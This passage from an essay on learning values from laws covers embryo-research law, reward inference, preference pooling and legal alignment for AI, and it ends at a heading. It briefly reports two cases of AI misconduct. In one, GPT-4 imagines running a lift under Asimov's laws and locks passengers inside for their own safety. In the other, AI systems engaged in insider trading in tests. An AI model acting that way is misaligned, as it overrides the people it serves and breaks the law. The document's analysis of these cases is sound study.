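The United States already had a relevant rule, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, named after two Republican congressmen. It forbids spending federal money to create embryos for research or to do research that destroys them. Congress first attached it to the health department's funding bill in the 1996 budget, as a *rider*, a clause on a side issue. Matthews and Yang (2019) report in *Politics and Policies Guiding Human Embryo Research in the United States* that Congress had repeated it word for word every year since. Scientists who work on embryos cannot use a microscope from a federally funded project or a building that federal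 grants help to maintain.

The rider is hard to remove, even though it isn't formally entrenched and expires unless Congress passes it again. Copying last year's text is easiest, and a member who wants the clause out has to start a fight over the budget of an enormous department. The rider has also left private embryo research less regulated, which its supporters almost certainly did not want. Since the National Institutes of Health fund no embryo research, they don't review it or set guidelines for it, and no federal law imposes a fourteen-day limit. In a state with no law of its own, a private laboratory can therefore keep an embryo past day 14, which is illegal in Britain.

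Lawyers in the Clinton administration concluded in 1999 that the rider did not cover stem cells that someone else had already taken from an embryo. President George W. Bush accepted this only in part. On 9 August 2001 he announced that the government would pay for research only on cell lines that already existed. He argued that those embryos were already dead and that the money could not encourage anyone to destroy more.

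This date resembles the exemption for drones registered before 1 March, but an independent principle fixes it quite precisely. An earlier date would have excluded some cells for no reason, and a later one would have given laboratories time to destroy more embryos. The date was also a convenient compromise for a president who had made a promise to religious conservatives and was hearing from many patients, so we can't tell from the date alone which consideration moved him.

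Germany, where taking stem cells from embryos was a crime, used the same idea in 2002. Researchers could import only cell lines produced before 1 January 2002, so that German demand would not lead anyone to destroy embryos. By 2008 scientists were complaining that the permitted lines were old and that many had been grown on mouse cells. The Bundestag voted by 346 to 228 to move the date to 1 May 2007.

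The new date also lay in the past, so it could not by itself have caused any embryos to be destroyed. But a foreign laboratory that had seen Germany move the date once might expect it to do so again, and produce new stem cell lines for the German market. The principle behind the date works only if people believe the date will not move, which is why supporters of the change promised to make it only once. Here the early decision had some moral weight simply because it was early, and a legislator could oppose the move without thinking that 2002 was a better year than 2007.

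Bush's date lasted until March 2009. Congress had twice voted to relax it and Bush had vetoed both bills, but Barack Obama, who disagreed with him, removed it without needing Congress. The rider stayed in force throughout Obama's presidency. In 2010 a federal judge ruled that it forbade the stem cell funding Obama had expanded. An appeals court rejected this in 2011, partly because Congress had passed the rider year after year knowing that the government was paying for the research. The court took these votes as a sign that Congress approved of the funding. That may be right, but the rider was part of the bill that funded the health department, so a member could have voted for it without having any opinion about stem cells.

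France tries to make repetition more deliberate by requiring Parliament to review its bioethics law. The 1994 law called for a review within five years, and later versions have contained similar clauses. Parliament has been late every time, revising the law in 2004, 2011 and 2021, but it has gradually changed its position. The 1994 law banned research on embryos, the 2004 revision allowed exceptions, and a separate law in 2013 replaced the ban with a system of permits. In 2021 Parliament loosened the rules for stem cells further and set a fourteen-day limit for embryos. The debate is starting again, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next update might mean for embryos, stem cells and the embryo-like structures that scientists now grow from those cells.

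### Does age count in a rule's favour?

Edmund Burke, the Irish-born politician who attacked the French Revolution in 1790, thought that each person has only a small stock of reason and does better to draw on what nations have built up over the ages. An inherited rule may contain wisdom that nobody can now put into words. The economist Friedrich Hayek later explained how rules could come to hold such wisdom. He argued that communities follow different rules, mostly without having designed them, and that those with better rules prosper and others copy them. A rule that survives this process has passed more tests than any committee could devise, even if the people who follow it can't say what it is for.

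Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, took the opposite view in an 1897 lecture. He found it revolting to have no better reason for a rule than that it dated from the time of Henry IV, and worse still if the original grounds had vanished and the rule survived from "blind imitation of the past". He had earlier described how a rule can outlast the need that created it, after which people invent a new reason for it. The insurers in the drone town do something similar when they defend the 1911 by-law without mentioning horses.

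A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that a useful rule has probability $s_u$ of surviving any given year and a harmful one has probability $s_h$. If a rule has survived $n$ years, the odds that it is useful have grown by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{s_u}{s_h}\right)^n$$

If 98 per cent of useful rules and 90 per cent of harmful ones survive each year, thirty years of survival multiplies the odds that a rule is useful by about 13. That is strong evidence, and Burke would be right to respect it. But if repeal is so difficult that 97 per cent of harmful rules survive each year, the factor is only about 1.4. Hayek's argument depends on harmful rules dying off faster than useful ones, and Pierson's account of politics gives several reasons to doubt that they do.

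Evidence about the gap between the two rates is therefore more useful than the age of a rule. Burke and Hayek's view would gain support if places that could easily drop a rule kept it, if they dropped it and then brought it back, or if separate places arrived at the same rule without copying. Holmes's view would gain support if people abandoned a rule as soon as leaving became easy, or if its defenders kept changing their reasons while the rule stayed the same. American courts have given Holmes's view some support by keeping old rulings on bank records that they will no longer extend.

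The evidence on modified crops mostly supports Holmes. England left the EU's rule soon after it could. Other countries had meanwhile grown the crops for decades, and in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no solid evidence that food from them was riskier to eat than other food. The Academies also described weeds that had evolved resistance to weedkillers as a major problem where farmers relied on weedkiller-tolerant crops. So experience gives some support to the new 2026 law's exclusion of weedkiller tolerance, but very little to the older idea that the method of altering a plant makes it dangerous.

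French embryo law supports Burke's view more strongly. Parliament has reopened the subject three times, with public consultation before the later revisions, and each time it relaxed some restrictions. But it has never let scientists fertilise eggs to create embryos for research. Habit could partly explain why that ban survived, but legislators kept it while dropping similar rules. The ban is therefore much better evidence of French values than the more than twenty renewals of Dickey-Wicker are of American values.

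## What does a system learn from outcomes with mixed causes?

Anyone who knows how Congress passes budgets will discount the many renewals of the Dickey-Wicker rider as evidence of what Americans value. A program that learned values only from a list of American laws would have no reason to discount them, and might count each renewal as more evidence of the same value. It could correct for this only if its designers gave it a model of how a legislature turns values into laws.

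*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a common method for learning values from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and the program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse method searches for a reward function that would explain behaviour already observed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what to do in every situation. A reward function may also carry over to new situations. A program that had inferred from the drone ban that the town council cared about falling objects could also help when the window-cleaning robot arrived, whereas one that copied the council could only repeat the ban.

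To infer a reward from behaviour, the program must assume something about how people choose, usually that they pick the best option apart from random slips. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers with limited attention on a road with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. A method that assumes unlimited attention may fit their behaviour by adding a reward for driving over ice.

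### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the chooser is. They divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. The reward $R$ holds what the chooser wants. The *planner* $p$ is whatever turns wants into behaviour, including the chooser's biases and mistakes. Together they produce a *policy* $\pi$, a complete list of what the chooser does in each situation:

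$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$ and wants to find the reward $R$, but doesn't know the planner that turns $R$ into $\pi$. Every reward is compatible with the observed policy, because there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. So whatever a machine then does on the chooser's behalf, there is a reward it can't rule out under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

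Milder ambiguities arise even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then fixes the reward only up to a term that depends on the chooser's situation, and that economists and computer scientists have standard ways of dealing with this. Watching the chooser in several environments can also help, but not when the planner is unknown. That problem remains even when, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, the observer knows the whole policy and can predict everything the chooser will do.

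They wrote about individual people. Reading the council as the planner and the town's values as the reward is an extension that they did not make. The proof carries over, since it needs only a reward, a policy and something that connects them, though a town is a less natural owner of a single reward than a person is. Here are some of the pairs that would produce exactly the same rulings:

| What the town values | How the council turns it into rulings |
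|---|---|
| Safety | reasons from it, with lapses |
| Nothing | issues this list of rulings regardless |
| Exactly the rulings it got | always does what the town values most |
| The opposite of every ruling it got | always does what the town values least |
| Danger | the council in the top row, with its aims reversed |

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The three middle rows do well on this measure because each adds almost nothing to the list of rulings. The bottom row is about as simple as the top one, because it only reverses the reward and the planner's response to rewards, and the two reversals cancel out. So a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a town that wants its people safe from one that wants parcels to land on them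 but whose council keeps ruling against that aim.

Their argument is weaker where they conjecture that the true pair is more complicated than the trivial ones. They support this partly by pointing out how much detail an accurate account of human bias would need. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. But the same biases also produced the behaviour, so its shortest description may have to include them too. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and they don't give up on simplicity just because one could also divide it trivially, into no laws and a very long list of events.

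This objection may give a reason to prefer the top row to the three middle ones, but not to the bottom row, which is about as simple as the top row however complicated the top row is. To rule out the bottom row, somebody has to assume that a council serves its town's values more often than it frustrates them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption a *normative assumption*, meaning one that can't be learned from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and mostly make the same ones.

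### Governments as choosers

Few people would believe the perverse pairs, but some plausible pairs are just as hard to separate. Economists have encountered them because they have long inferred what governments value from what governments do. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, worked out what rule the California Division of Highways acted as if it followed when choosing freeway routes, and tested whether politics had influenced those choices.

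*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how an algorithm could learn a policy maker's way of weighing one person's benefit against another's. Some policy makers would rather give one person 3 and another nothing than give each of them 1, and others would not. The paper proves that the number of past decisions the algorithm needs grows only a little faster than the number of people affected, even if it doesn't know in advance how much each person counts. One of its examples is American health officials' decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic, where it assumes the officials acted in the public interest. If they had been doing favours for restaurant owners, the algorithm would give restaurant owners a large weight, which would describe the officials accurately but be a poor account of what the public values.

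Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, looked for the values that would make American income tax from 1979 to 2010 the best one. The answer depends on how strongly the government thinks people respond to tax. They cite a calculation by Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez for a top rate of 42.5 per cent. That rate is best if the government cares almost nothing about an extra dollar for the very rich but believes they respond extremely strongly, with an elasticity of 0.9, meaning that their taxable income rises by 0.9 per cent when the share they keep rises by 1 per cent. It is also best if the government believes the elasticity is a more ordinary 0.25 and thinks an extra dollar for the very rich is worth 72 cents of public money. The government might also believe the elasticity is ordinary and care little for the rich, but have given way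 to their lobbyists.

Lockwood and Weinzierl could not tell which explanation was right. A large majority of Americans consistently said that high earners should pay more, and only a minority thought officials paid attention to the average citizen, which suggests that the tax code did not reflect public values. But the researchers' own survey suggested that such answers may depend on what information people receive first. The values inferred from tax policy also changed over time. Policy before a 1986 reform implied much less concern for high earners, or a much weaker belief that taxes do harm, than policy afterwards. Americans may have changed their minds that much in a few years, but a change in who influenced Congress would look the same in the tax data.

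Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied the method to the tax plans of four parties in the 2002 election. All four, from the socialists to the conservative liberals, gave more weight to people on middle incomes than to the poor and stayed close to the weights in the existing tax system. They call these "political weights", because a party's plans also reflect its wish to win votes and join a coalition. Someone who mistook these weights for the parties' values would think Dutch socialists cared more about the middle class than about the poor.

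### A hundred rulings

Suppose a system is given 100 of the town council's past rulings on machines. In 90 of them, the safety principle and the couriers' interest favored the same ruling, and the council made it. In the other 10 they conflicted, and the council sided with the couriers 7 times. These numbers are invented, but American margarine law, where preventing fraud and protecting dairies called for the same rules for decades, can't have been very different.

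Suppose 100 new cases arrive. Technology has changed, so the principle and the interest disagree in 50 of them, and the council still sides with the couriers in 7 out of 10 disagreements.

| | Past rulings it matches | New rulings it matches | New cases where it goes against the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow the principle" | 93 | 65 | 0 |
| "Follow the interest" | 97 | 85 | 50 |
| The council itself | | | 35 |

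A system that picks the better-fitting rule will follow the interest, and it may be very confident. If it assumes that the council departs from its true rule by accident in 5 per cent of cases, those four extra matches multiply the odds in favour of the interest by 19⁴, or about 130,000.

The system then goes against the principle more often than the council it learned from, because the council followed the principle in three of the ten hard cases and the system treated those three as mistakes. Testing it on new rulings wouldn't reveal the problem, because the rule "follow the interest" matches 85 of them and "follow the principle" matches only 65.

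Instead of choosing one rule, a better-designed system could learn that the council always acts when principle and interest agree, and sides with the couriers 70 per cent of the time when they don't. That describes the council correctly, but two accounts of the town's values fit it equally well. The town may value safety, with the council giving in to the couriers in 7 out of 10 hard cases, or it may value the couriers' livelihoods, with the council neglecting them in 3 out of 10. Both accounts predict the same ruling with the same probability in every case. With 10,000 rulings instead of 100, the system could estimate the 70 per cent figure more precisely, but it would be no closer to choosing between the two accounts.

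These accounts differ about the planner, so choosing between them requires evidence about it, such as a letter in which the couriers threaten to stop the evening run to the pharmacy. Even that might not be enough, because a town can sincerely care whether its couriers have work, and then their influence would not be purely a distortion. Anyone who decides which part of the council's behaviour is distortion has already decided much about what the town values, which is what the system was supposed to find out.

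### Pooled judgments

The trouble grows when the data come from many choosers. Developers of chatbots ask large numbers of people which of two answers they prefer, and train a *reward model* to predict the choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score well. The usual version assumes that an answer $a$ with score $u(a)$ beats an answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

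so that people choose the better answer most of the time and sometimes slip. People who want different things don't fit this formula, because their disagreements aren't slips.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the model, such as who is choosing, what instructions they received or which day of the week it is. In a database of rulings, a threat from the couriers would be hidden context unless somebody had recorded it.

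One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Suppose that 80 per cent of its users are well off and find information about grants for poor students slightly annoying (a value of −1), while the other 20 per cent find it extremely useful (+10). The information has an average value of +1.2, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it, so the model learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the average value, even with an unlimited number of them.

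They also prove that, with enough data, the usual method instead ranks options by their *Borda count*, a score from a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo, whose work long predates chatbots.

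To see how this can affect rulings, suppose a system pools the views of 100 town councils on pavement robots. Sixty councils prefer a ban, then licences, then no restrictions. The other forty prefer licences, then no restrictions, then a ban.

| Option | Preferred to a ban by | Preferred to licences by | Preferred to a free-for-all by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
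| Licences | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Free-for-all | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Licences come first, although 60 of the 100 councils prefer a ban to anything else. If nobody had asked about a free-for-all, the ban would have won by 60 to 40, so asking about an option that no council wanted most changed the result. Halpern and colleagues also point out that many developers replace each set of answers with the majority's choice before training. This amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests each option wins and would put the ban first.

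Licences may well be the best policy here. The Borda count favours options that few people strongly oppose, which many would consider a virtue. But the answer depended on which options one person listed and how another cleaned the data, and they may not have realised they were choosing a voting rule for a hundred towns. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective of this kind defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers intended one. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, warns that a single reward fitted to judgments from many cultures could produce a rule that none of those cultures holds.

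Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a real collection of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then scored pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52 per cent of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness 4 per cent. The model trained on both preferred it 25 per cent of the time, a compromise that nobody who wrote the instructions for either half had asked for.

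### Cases nobody has ruled on

Mixed causes are sometimes harmless. If the safety principle and the couriers' interest also agree in every new case, it doesn't matter which one the system learned. Pooling different people's preferences can be harmless too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) covers pairs of options that people rank the same way whatever their hidden context. A pooled model will rank such a pair correctly, because someone who prefers a licence to a free-for-all also prefers the licence to everything they like less than a free-for-all. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling also ranks options by their average value when the disagreements are random and affect every option alike. The couriers' influence doesn't meet that condition, because it always favours the couriers.

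Small distortions usually do little damage. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the chooser is close to what the method assumes, the learned reward works about as well in a new environment as the chooser's behaviour would justify. Some users also want the system to learn the mixture of causes. A lawyer advising the drone company needs to know what the council will do, and a system that has learned the couriers' influence will be more useful for that.

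These conditions are least likely to hold for tasks that have no human precedent. In the drone town, reasons based on safety, trade, the church and the by-law all supported the ban on drones, but they conflicted over each of the next four machines. New technology also changes who gains and who loses, so an interest that once coincided with a principle may no longer do so.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how little old behaviour may reveal about such cases. They imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works on its present patients. It then starts treating patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The researchers construct two models of the disease that agree on everything the system has observed. For the new patients, one model has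 the first treatment helping 20 per cent and the second 80 per cent, while the other has the first helping 80 per cent and the second 40 per cent. An observer can't tell from the system's record which model it has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose. In their analysis, prediction is easier when the new condition was already common in the old data. Their paper is about predicting machines, but a machine that tries to predict a council from its rulings faces the same difficulty.

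Where a precedent exists, people can notice a mistake. If the system would allow pavement robots and the council bans them, somebody will ask why. The council may have given more weight to the couriers' interests than to safety, but judges can dissent from a ruling, as in *Olmstead*, and a later court can overturn it. But if a household robot has to decide whether to tell the insurer about a loose stair carpet, and no council or court has considered the question, there is no ruling to compare its decision with. The decision will depend entirely on the rule the robot learned from other cases, and the family may not find out about it until the premium goes up.

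## Is law still a good source of values for AI systems?

The household robot's designers could have it obey the law directly, and reason as lawyers do where the law is unclear, rather than rely only on a rule inferred from old rulings. Researchers call this *legal alignment*, the design of AI systems that follow legal rules, principles and methods. John Nay, an American researcher in law and computing, proposed an early version in 2022, arguing that lawmaking and legal interpretation already turn vague human values into directives that a machine could learn. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the work since then and argue for the approach.

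### The case for the law

They object to who writes the rules now. AI companies mostly train their systems to follow documents the companies wrote, or to please individual users. Outsiders rarely see how a company chose its principles. In a democracy, people can write to legislators, comment on draft regulations, sit on juries and challenge a rule in court. Officials often have to give reasons, and an American court can strike down an agency's decision because the reasons were bad. People who disagree about whether an act is right can often still agree on how to find out whether it is lawful.

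Law is also more detailed than a company's document, which might illustrate "uphold fairness" with a few short examples. Courts have spent centuries applying such words to real disputes. When a legislature changes a rule, a system that follows the law gets the new rule without its maker having to decide anything. Obeying the law would also prevent a good deal of harm. Insider trading, for example, is already illegal, and some AI systems have engaged in it in tests.

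Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a *lower bound*, the least an AI system should do. They don't claim that law contains all of morality. Law doesn't address many important questions, and it encodes only a small part of what a community values.

They describe three pathways. The first uses the content of law. A coding agent that builds a website would check the licences and not copy other people's photographs. The second uses legal methods. If a user asked an AI system with instructions to "respect privacy" to unmask an anonymous account, the system would look at how similar cases were decided and consider the purpose of the instruction. The third uses legal structures, such as the duties of people who act for others. An assistant that handles somebody's money would stay within its authority, avoid conflicts of interest and ask when its instructions were unclear.

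The mixed causes of law affect these pathways differently. American copyright lasts for seventy years after an author's death, partly because film studios and music publishers lobbied for the 1998 extension. The coding agent can obey the rule without knowing this. But if it inferred from the rule that Americans care about the wishes of authors who died sixty years ago, it would be mistaking what was mostly the studios' preference for a public value.

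Legal methods can pass on the bargains behind past cases, since a lawyer who reasons from precedent takes over whatever produced it. Legal structures are the least exposed to this problem, because their users can check whether they work. A rule that an assistant must not profit at its client's expense is useful whoever first asked for it. But the origins of a structure can still be disputed. In the nineteenth century, British and American courts held that workers could not sue their employer for an injury caused by a fellow worker's carelessness. Historians still disagree about whether the judges were reasoning from contract law or helping the railways.

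### Principles and analogies

The second pathway has the most developed theory. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025) compares training an AI system with jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide cases. Both a judge working from precedents and a language model working from training data have to extend old patterns to new cases, and often more than one extension fits.

One way to choose between them is to consult principles. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the company Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of them. A model also judges which of two answers follows a principle better, replacing the human raters, and its choices train the final system. Anthropic's first list drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service. (Caputo remarks that more people may have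 agreed to the second.)

Caputo compares this with Dworkin's two tests for a legal decision. The decision must fit the existing law well enough, and among the readings that fit, the judge should choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo matches the first test to *pretraining*, in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of text, and the second to the later training on principles.

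Sunstein prefers to start from cases. A lawyer finds a settled case that resembles the new one and works out a principle that explains it, going no deeper than necessary. A University of Washington team has designed a similar approach for AI. They took questions from an online legal advice forum and asked experts which of several possible answers they preferred and what would change their minds. For a question about a mobile game company, for example, it mattered whether many of the players were children. A language model then varied the cases along those lines, and members of the public judged the results. When Caputo described the project, the team had not yet used its collection of cases to train a language model.

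These methods make different assumptions about how people decided the past cases. Dworkin's judge discards any theory that states no principle of justice, even if it matches the rulings. In the drone town, the judge would immediately reject "the couriers should get what they want" but might keep "people deserve some protection against losing their livelihood overnight". The councillors' actual motives don't matter, because the judge is trying to make the best sense of the rulings, not to explain how they came about.

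This would partly correct for the bargaining. As Caputo points out, ordinary pretraining has no such filter, so a model keeps whatever pattern predicts best, and in the hundred rulings that pattern was the couriers' interest. But Dworkin's filter works only if the judge already knows what counts as a principle of justice. An AI system would need that knowledge before it read the council's rulings, so it couldn't learn it from the rulings themselves.

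Sunstein's method treats certain past decisions as fixed points and reasons from them, without requiring any opinion about motives. A decision that the couriers got by a threat therefore becomes a fixed point just like one that everybody thought right. The method also needs some account of which similarities matter, as Sunstein came to accept. A pavement robot resembles a drone because it delivers parcels without a courier, but differs from one because it doesn't fly over the street. A system trained on the council's past rulings will probably learn that the first feature is the one that matters.

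Fixed points can also change. Sunstein's 1993 examples included *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's 1973 decision on abortion, which the Court overruled in 2022. A system trained on the law before 2022 would have learned what the Court then required, but it would have badly overestimated how much Americans agreed about abortion.

Caputo proposes combining the two approaches. People on a discussion platform would choose or write principles, a model would generate sample cases that test them, and the same people would decide the cases. When people with different principles chose the same result, they would have reached what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

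This would help with the problem of mixed causes, because the record would show who agreed for which reasons, which a council's minutes seldom do reliably. But the judgments would come from whoever used the platform, so the programme would lose much of the legitimacy that legislatures and courts were supposed to supply. Anthropic has run a smaller experiment of this kind, in which about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles. The resulting list of 75 overlapped with the company's own by about half. Caputo notes that this was still majority rule, since a principle most participants chose would also bind the users who had rejected it. He also says only experiments can show which of his proposals would work.

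### Reading rules as courts do

Even a short rule can have effects its author didn't expect. Researchers asked GPT-4 to imagine operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and asked for the lobby, GPT-4 decided to shut the doors and keep them inside for their own safety.

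*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that written rules need rules of interpretation. Courts use conventions called *canons*, such as reading a general word in light of the specific words around it. The researchers tested whether canons would make AI systems more consistent.

Researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked five open models whether a chatbot's replies in real conversations complied with them. On 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. On a rule about wanting only humanity's benefit, they were not unanimous in over 85 per cent. The researchers then used 5,000 conversations to test twelve strategies, based on legal practice, for telling the models how to interpret the five most disputed rules.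 Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models were given no strategy. Most of the strategies reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did on others.

In a second test, the researchers used one model to apply each rule in twelve ways, as if it were twelve readers, and another to reword the rule so that the readers would agree more often. Disagreement is scored from 0, when all the readers agree, to 1, when they split evenly. A score of 0.41 is about what you would get if exactly one of the twelve readers dissented every time.

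| Original rule, shortened | Reworded rule, shortened | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
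| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements, and they held on conversations that the researchers had not used to reword the rules. The top row suggests that some of the agreement came from weakening the rule. A reply about soup does not promote torture, but a literal reader could say that it fails to oppose torture, as the old rule requires. The new rule avoids that problem, but it also lets the chatbot say nothing when a user praises torture while asking for help with an essay, where the old rule requires it to object. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning for the versions in the table, which seems generous in this case. The researchers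 accept that agreement among readers does not guarantee that those readers have found what the rule's author meant.

Sometimes a rule never had a single meaning. He and his colleagues observe, much as Sunstein did, that vague drafting helps win votes. The drone town's council might ban "unsafe deliveries" with half its members thinking of falling parcels and the other half of robots that compete with the couriers. Applying a canon would give the same reading every time. People could then plan around the rule, which matters a lot, but the reading would not be evidence of what the council valued.

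### Deserving obedience

A general objection is that a law can come from a process that people should respect and still be poor evidence of what they value. Suppose two people with equal claims to a house agree to toss a coin for it. The loser ought to accept the result, but it doesn't show who needed the house more.

A grocer in 1930 had good reason to pay the federal tax on yellow margarine, because Congress had passed it openly, the Supreme Court had upheld it, and voters could remove the members who supported it. But none of that shows that Americans wanted yellow margarine to cost more. As with Stigler's oil quota, the law's survival is better evidence of what people would tolerate than of what they wanted.

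Advocates of legal alignment have several possible replies. Kolt and colleagues describe legal rules as society's best attempt to resolve its disagreements, which suggests that people value fair compromise itself. This seems right. For example, many people who would have chosen a different limit on embryo research were glad that the fourteen-day rule settled the question.

But such people value an agreement that the affected parties reached about the case in front of them. If a system uses the fourteen-day limit to derive a general theory of when living things deserve protection, and applies it to something Parliament never discussed, the agreement does not cover that case. The reply also depends on the compromise being fair. Dairy farmers had an organised lobby for most of the time the margarine tax was in force, while the families who bought margarine did not.

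The second reply is that company rules are bargains too, and less open ones. Lawyers worry about liability, the sales department worries about customers, and no court reviews the result. This is a strong argument for giving law more authority than a company's document, but a weaker one for treating law as evidence of good values, because flaws in company rules don't make law more reliable. The two sources also aren't fully independent, since companies lobby over AI law. Still, they are distorted in partly different ways, so a value that appears in both is better supported than one that appears in only one.

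Some legal texts are also better evidence than others. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, no government voted against it, although eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had accepted such a list "on condition that no one asks us why". An agreement among parties with such different interests is hard to explain by any one party's interests. But the declaration is also very general, so it offers little guidance on pavement robots.

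The best reply is that the law can serve as a lower bound without being the truth about values. A system can keep the company's drones on the ground because the council banned them, without having to explain the ban. On this view the law's origins do not matter, just as they did not matter to the grocer.

Some laws demand things nobody should do. Kolt and colleagues say that a properly designed system clearly must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about a tax that mainly harms a minority with too little political power to change it. They suggest international human rights as a check, and warn that systems that choose which laws to obey could weaken the rule of law. To recognise an unjust law, though, a system needs some idea of justice that does not come from that law. The lower bound is therefore a good reason to obey most laws, but it leaves open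 where the system's values should come from.

### Obeying and extending

Separating obeying a law from generalising from it makes most of the disagreement about legal alignment easier to handle. A system obeys a law when it applies it to a case the law covers, and generalises when it uses the law to work out what to do in a case the law does not cover. Whether the law is valid and not monstrous matters for both, but generalising also depends on why people adopted the law, because the reason determines which new cases are similar.

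Suppose the drone company builds a delivery machine that runs along a cable over the street. The principle about shop signs would allow the machine because the cable holds it up, but it takes the couriers' work just as a drone does. If the ban says "any aircraft", a system can perhaps tell from the text whether the ban covers the machine. If it has to rely on the ban's purpose, it needs to know whether that purpose was to apply the principle or to protect the couriers' work.

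Courts usually accept a law's stated purpose and don't look for hidden motives, as the Supreme Court did in the margarine case. This is sensible for judges, because a council that dislikes the result can amend its ban. But a system that learns values this way may mistake the stated purpose for the real one, as it could by reading the nineteen speeches about falling parcels.

Frank Easterbrook, an American law professor who later became a judge, drew a stricter conclusion in 1983, arguing that legislation is often a compromise and that judges who extend it to cases the legislature did not settle may give one side more than it managed to win. In his view, courts should leave those cases alone unless the statute clearly gives them the power to develop it. This is good advice for an AI system when a rule appears to be a bargain. However, the five models that He and colleagues studied mostly read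 rules broadly when given no instructions, and their judgments agreed least with restrictive strategies, such as the canon that a court should not supply a case the text omits.

A system that kept strictly to the text would have its own faults. Kolt and colleagues worry that AI systems will find loopholes nobody has noticed, and want them to respect the spirit of the law as well as its letter. But finding the spirit means deciding what the law was for, which is hard when the law has mixed causes. Strict obedience can also go wrong because legislators write many laws on the assumption that people will sometimes break them. A self-driving ambulance that never exceeded the speed limit would be too slow in an emergency. If a council agreed to a low limit because everyone knew the police would ignore small excesses, a machine that obeyed it exactly would be following a stricter rule than anyone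 had agreed to.

No law covers whether the household robot should tell the insurer about the loose stair carpet, so the third pathway is more useful here than the first. The robot acts for the family, much as an employee would. It should not lie to the insurer, because fraud is illegal, and it should not go beyond its instructions. If they are unclear, it should ask. This won't work when a decision can't wait, or when the person giving the instructions is the problem. But it means the robot doesn't have to infer what society thinks about carpets, and someone in the family may decide to fix this one.

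## Can training separate the principle from the bargain?

Designers who want a system to extend old rules to new machines need a theory of what society values, though a household robot that asks the family before it acts can manage without one. Most of the legal text designers can train such a system on consists of official reasons. Researchers have begun to test what language models learn from that text.

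### Formalist machines

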